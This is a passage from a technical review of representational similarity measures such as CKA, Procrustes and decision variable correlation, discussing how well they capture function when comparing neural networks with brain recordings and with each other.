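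Data quality has better support as an explanation, because Li and colleagues varied it while keeping the rest of the training the same. Most of their images were shown only once, and neurons respond differently to the same image each time, so they trained a model to predict the responses and used its predictions as the target. When they used the raw responses instead, the networks did not gain the same robustness to noise. The brain-scan study also used predicted responses, and Kapitonova and Ball averaged responses over repeated reaches. In contrast, Notaro and colleagues found that single EEG trials of different imagined movements overlapped heavily.

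Besides being noisy, brain signals drift over time. Kapitonova and Ball note that early attempts to train image networks on EEG are disputed because the experimenters showed the images in blocks. With that design, a network could use the drift to learn when an image appeared instead of how the brain responded to it. Testing on held-out images from the same blocks would not reveal this.

The choice of score seems to matter less than expected, since networks became more robust with both similarity matching and regression. Li and colleagues matched similarities because a regression readout can compensate for many changes inside the network, so a good fit constrains the features only loosely. In the 2023 follow-up, however, a network learned to predict monkey V1 responses through a shallow readout, and the average pixel change needed to fool it still rose from 1.93 to 2.64 on the usual scale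 of 255 gray levels. The increase was larger for the network trained on mouse similarities, from 1.34 to 3.09, but the two experiments also differed in species, architecture and images, so they do not show which score is the better target.

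## How far the results carry over to ordinarily trained networks

The main objection to direct optimization is that it can find datasets that ordinary training might never produce. The optimizer adjusts the entries of the synthetic dataset $Y$ freely, without a network or a task to constrain them.

Networks can, in principle, reach such representations. Davari and colleagues changed a network's CKA values almost at will with little loss of accuracy, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. It covers activation functions such as ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The weights of such a network can change without changing the function it computes, and this can make a hidden layer more or less similar to a fixed reference. The limits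 on this similarity do not depend on which function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the upper limit is generally 1, even if the reference network computes an entirely different function. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input dimensions, so most image experiments meet this condition.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two-layer linear networks can be similar in representation but not in function, and vice versa. But networks that tolerate random changes to their weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. If ordinary training favors such networks, it will produce fewer extreme mismatches between representation and function than the theory allows.

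### Recurrent networks trained on the dots task

When Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks with the Mante and Siegel recordings, they trained the networks only on simplified versions of the two dots tasks, not toward the recordings. One architecture was the LSTM, a standard recurrent network with gated memory. The other two were continuous-time networks, which differ in where the nonlinearity $f$ acts:

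$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+Wr+Bu+b,\quad r=f(h)+\xi$$

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt}=-r+f(Wr+Bu+b)+\xi$$

Here $u$ is the input, $r$ the firing rates, $h$ the membrane potentials and $\xi$ random noise. The firing rates in the second network are a smoothed version of those in the first.

Cloos and colleagues compared the scores with two baselines. For the neuron-split baseline, they divided the recorded neurons into separate groups and compared the groups with each other. A network that matches this score is as similar to the recorded neurons as other neurons from the same recording are. The condition-average baseline is a version of the recordings that keeps only the time course common to all conditions.

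The scores weight variance differently, which could explain why they ranked different networks as most like the brain and gave different results on whether most networks beat either baseline. For example, the shared time course might be a single component with half the variance, while the differences between conditions split the other half equally across ten components.

| What the compared table contains | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes | Plain regression |
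|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared time course | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the differences between conditions | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A network with all the task information but the wrong time course would score the same as the condition-average baseline on three of these measures and far lower on CKA.

Because all of these networks had learned a task that requires the cue, their rankings cannot show whether a high score guarantees it.

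### Deleting components from a language model

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) started from trained networks and checked whether changes in a score followed changes in function. In one experiment they took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. With all 768 components, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

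A difference counted as detectable once the damaged layer scored as less similar to the original than the same layer of a BERT trained from a different random initialization.

| Measure | Components deleted before the difference was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The CKA score between the layer and the original therefore stayed high until only about 23 components remained. This agrees well with the optimization experiments, in which CKA was close to its maximum before $Y$ contained the smaller components.

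Projection-weighted CCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis, looks best here, but it is sensitive to differences that hardly matter. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA was the best of the three measures at matching corresponding layers.

Deleting components is still an artificial intervention. Ding and colleagues also compared networks that differed only through training. They used the most accurate network as the reference. Across the other networks, they calculated the rank correlation between a network's distance from the reference and how far its accuracy fell below the reference's.

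| What differed between the representations | Measure of function | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and deleted components | Film-review probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random start and layer | Film-review probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
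| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA does clearly worse on the tests that delete components from a network. When the networks differ only through training, its disadvantage is smaller or absent, and on the last two tests no measure works well. The third row is the most interesting for ordinary practice. Its 100 networks performed about equally well on normal sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Procrustes picked up more of that variation than CKA, even though Ding and colleagues calculated both from the networks' responses to normal sentences.

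### The ReSi benchmark

Procrustes has less of an advantage in a broader comparison. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures for graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or individual predictions. In the other four, the experimenters create the differences deliberately, for example by training some networks on images with a marker that reveals the label and others on images with a random marker. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups.

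No measure did well throughout. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Below are the rank correlations between similarity scores and differences in predicted probabilities for one network and dataset from each domain.

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
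| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

In the same examples, CKA perfectly separated image networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or fully random labels, scoring 1.00, while Procrustes scored 0.72. Angular and ordinary Procrustes scored the same because they rank networks identically, so the stretched scale that helps angular Procrustes in the optimization plots gives it no advantage here.

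CKA is insensitive to small components, but that does not necessarily make it the worse choice for comparing networks trained in similar ways. Small components also contain differences that come from random initialization and don't affect the output, and a measure that gives these components more weight also picks up these differences. Klabunde and colleagues caution that they cannot fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behavior could still work differently inside.

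### Useful features with little variance

CKA's insensitivity to low-variance directions matters most if networks keep important information there. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that networks often do. They trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had its own output, so neither was more important to the task.

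In the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but they had to keep at least four to raise its accuracy on the hard one above chance.

If each feature lies along its own principal component, replacing the hard feature with noise would leave CKA at 0.99 or higher. NBS would fall to 0.95 and angular Procrustes to about 0.80.

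Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features comes from the order of learning. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, as expected if features learned earlier take up more of the variance. The rest seems to arise because a network can build a hard feature from several different intermediate steps, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

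In one exception, residual networks trained on pictures of single objects learned color first but gave more variance to shape. In another, small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly favoring the hard feature.

A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare networks trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. This is the closest thing to the Siegel result without optimizing the similarity score directly, since two ordinarily trained networks look alike even though only one of them learned to compute the hard feature.

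Lampinen and colleagues speculated in 2024 that the most complex signals in a brain might lie in its low-variance components too, though nobody knows how common this is. If they do, a model could explain most of the variance in brain activity and still miss those signals. The researchers added that brains probably learn by different rules than artificial networks and have to save energy, which could change the pattern.

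### Checks on a score

The easiest check for anyone who reports a similarity score or trains on one is to find out what the score means for their dataset. Cloos and colleagues recommend optimizing synthetic data to the same score and decoding the task variables from those data. On the Siegel data, for instance, this would show that an angular Procrustes score of 0.6, which may seem respectable, is below the level at which the synthetic data encoded the cue. Because this threshold depends partly on the optimizer, it is better to treat it as a warning level than as a pass mark.

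*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a calibration that sets a lower limit for similarity scores. It repeatedly shuffles the stimuli in one system and recalculates the score, which shows how high the score gets when there is no relationship. The calibration then sets scores below a cutoff from this distribution to zero and rescales the rest so that a perfect match is still 1. This would catch scores that are high only because the layers are wide or the stimuli are few, but it would not catch a missing cue.

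As a second check, Cloos and colleagues recommend counting how many PCs of the recordings the synthetic data have captured when they reach the reported score. One can also measure how well the network predicts each PC directly, without the optimizer, using held-out rows so that a wide layer cannot fit the PCs by chance. If, for example, the cue can be decoded from the recordings only once the sixth PC is included, and the network predicts only the first three, the high overall score is little evidence that the network encodes the cue.

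Held-out stimuli catch a different problem, a network that fits the particular images in a dataset. Anyone who trains a network on a score has to keep these stimuli out of both the training and the regression. Even then, the best-fitting model may be the wrong one. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. They then used each fitted model in turn to simulate human answers, refitted all 20 to those answers, and tested them on new images. The model that had produced the answers performed best less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of simulated trials, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to the linear fit, which changes the models' similarity structure enough for one to be mistaken for another. Their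 data were judgments, not neural recordings, but researchers fit models to neurons with similarly flexible linear maps.

A second, stricter measure would catch some of the differences that the first misses. Procrustes is a natural choice alongside plain regression and CKA, since both can be high when it is low, although it can miss a small cue too. During training, the second measure should stay out of the objective, so that the network isn't optimized to score well on it. The theorems in *Contravariance Theory* suggest that the choice of measure hardly matters for networks without redundant units, but few people can be sure that their network has none.

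### Testing function directly

The remaining check is whether the two systems support the same decisions. Comparing decoding accuracy is a start, but two equally accurate systems can disagree about individual stimuli. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) proposes a measure that captures such disagreements.

Decision variable correlation (DVC) compares two systems using the direction in each one's activity that best separates two categories, such as cars and chairs. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which is close to the middle if the image is hard to classify. DVC is the correlation between the two systems' decision variables, calculated within each category and averaged over all pairs of categories. It is high if the cars closest to the chairs along one system's direction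 are also closest along the other's.

Noise in the recordings lowers this correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons or units into two halves and calculate

$$\mathrm{DVC}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

The numerator is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of one system and a half of the other. The denominator is the geometric mean of the two correlations between halves of the same system.

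In recordings from visual areas V4 and IT, made with the 3,200 object images in the Majaj dataset, two monkeys had a DVC of 0.57 with each other. The average DVC between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.29. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower DVC with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70), and this decline also appeared in recordings from another monkey and with several variations of the method. Earlier work with Brain-Score had instead found that more accurate networks matched the brain better, at least up to a point.

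Before looking for the best direction, Qian and colleagues reduce each system to its top 25 principal components. Those were enough to separate these object categories, but the reduction would discard a task variable that lies in the smaller components.

Qian and colleagues measured DVC only in existing networks and recordings and report no test under direct optimization. The formula suggests at least one way an optimizer could inflate the score. Suppose each half of $Y$ has a correlation of 0.75 with perfectly reliable recordings, and the halves make opposite errors. The correlation between the halves is then 0.125, and the corrected DVC is about 2.1. Optimizing the uncorrected correlation would avoid this inflation.

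Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, count information only if a given kind of decoder can use it. For their functional score, they stitch network A to network B's classifier and divide the resulting accuracy by B's normal accuracy. They repeat this in the other direction and keep the lower ratio. Both directions matter because a layer that contains all of another layer's information and more can replace it, while the reverse may fail. For representational similarity, they predict each set of activations from the other and keep the lower $R^2$.

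In a comparison of 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the chance that the functional score exceeded 0.95 approached 1 as the two-way $R^2$ approached 1. Many pairs with a low $R^2$ also had a high functional score, so similar representations were sufficient for similar function but not necessary.

Their results also include some of the best evidence for the objection to direct optimization. In fully connected networks, CKA shared 94 percent of its variance with the $R^2$ from fitting a near-rotation with rescaling. When the fit is an exact rotation with rescaling, that $R^2$ is the square of NBS. CKA and Procrustes-style scores can therefore agree closely across ordinary networks, even though an optimizer can make them differ widely.

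Almudévar and Ortega did not test either of their scores under direct optimization. Cloos and colleagues optimized one direction of the two-way $R^2$ with an unrestricted linear map, the prediction of $X$ from $Y$. On the Siegel data, this came close to 1 while much of the cue was missing from $Y$. Adding the other direction would not help, because $X$ can easily predict a $Y$ that differs from it only by lacking some information. The stitching score is more promising, since choosing the cue as the task would reward $Y$ for encoding it. However, it would not show whether $Y$ encodes variables that the task does not require.
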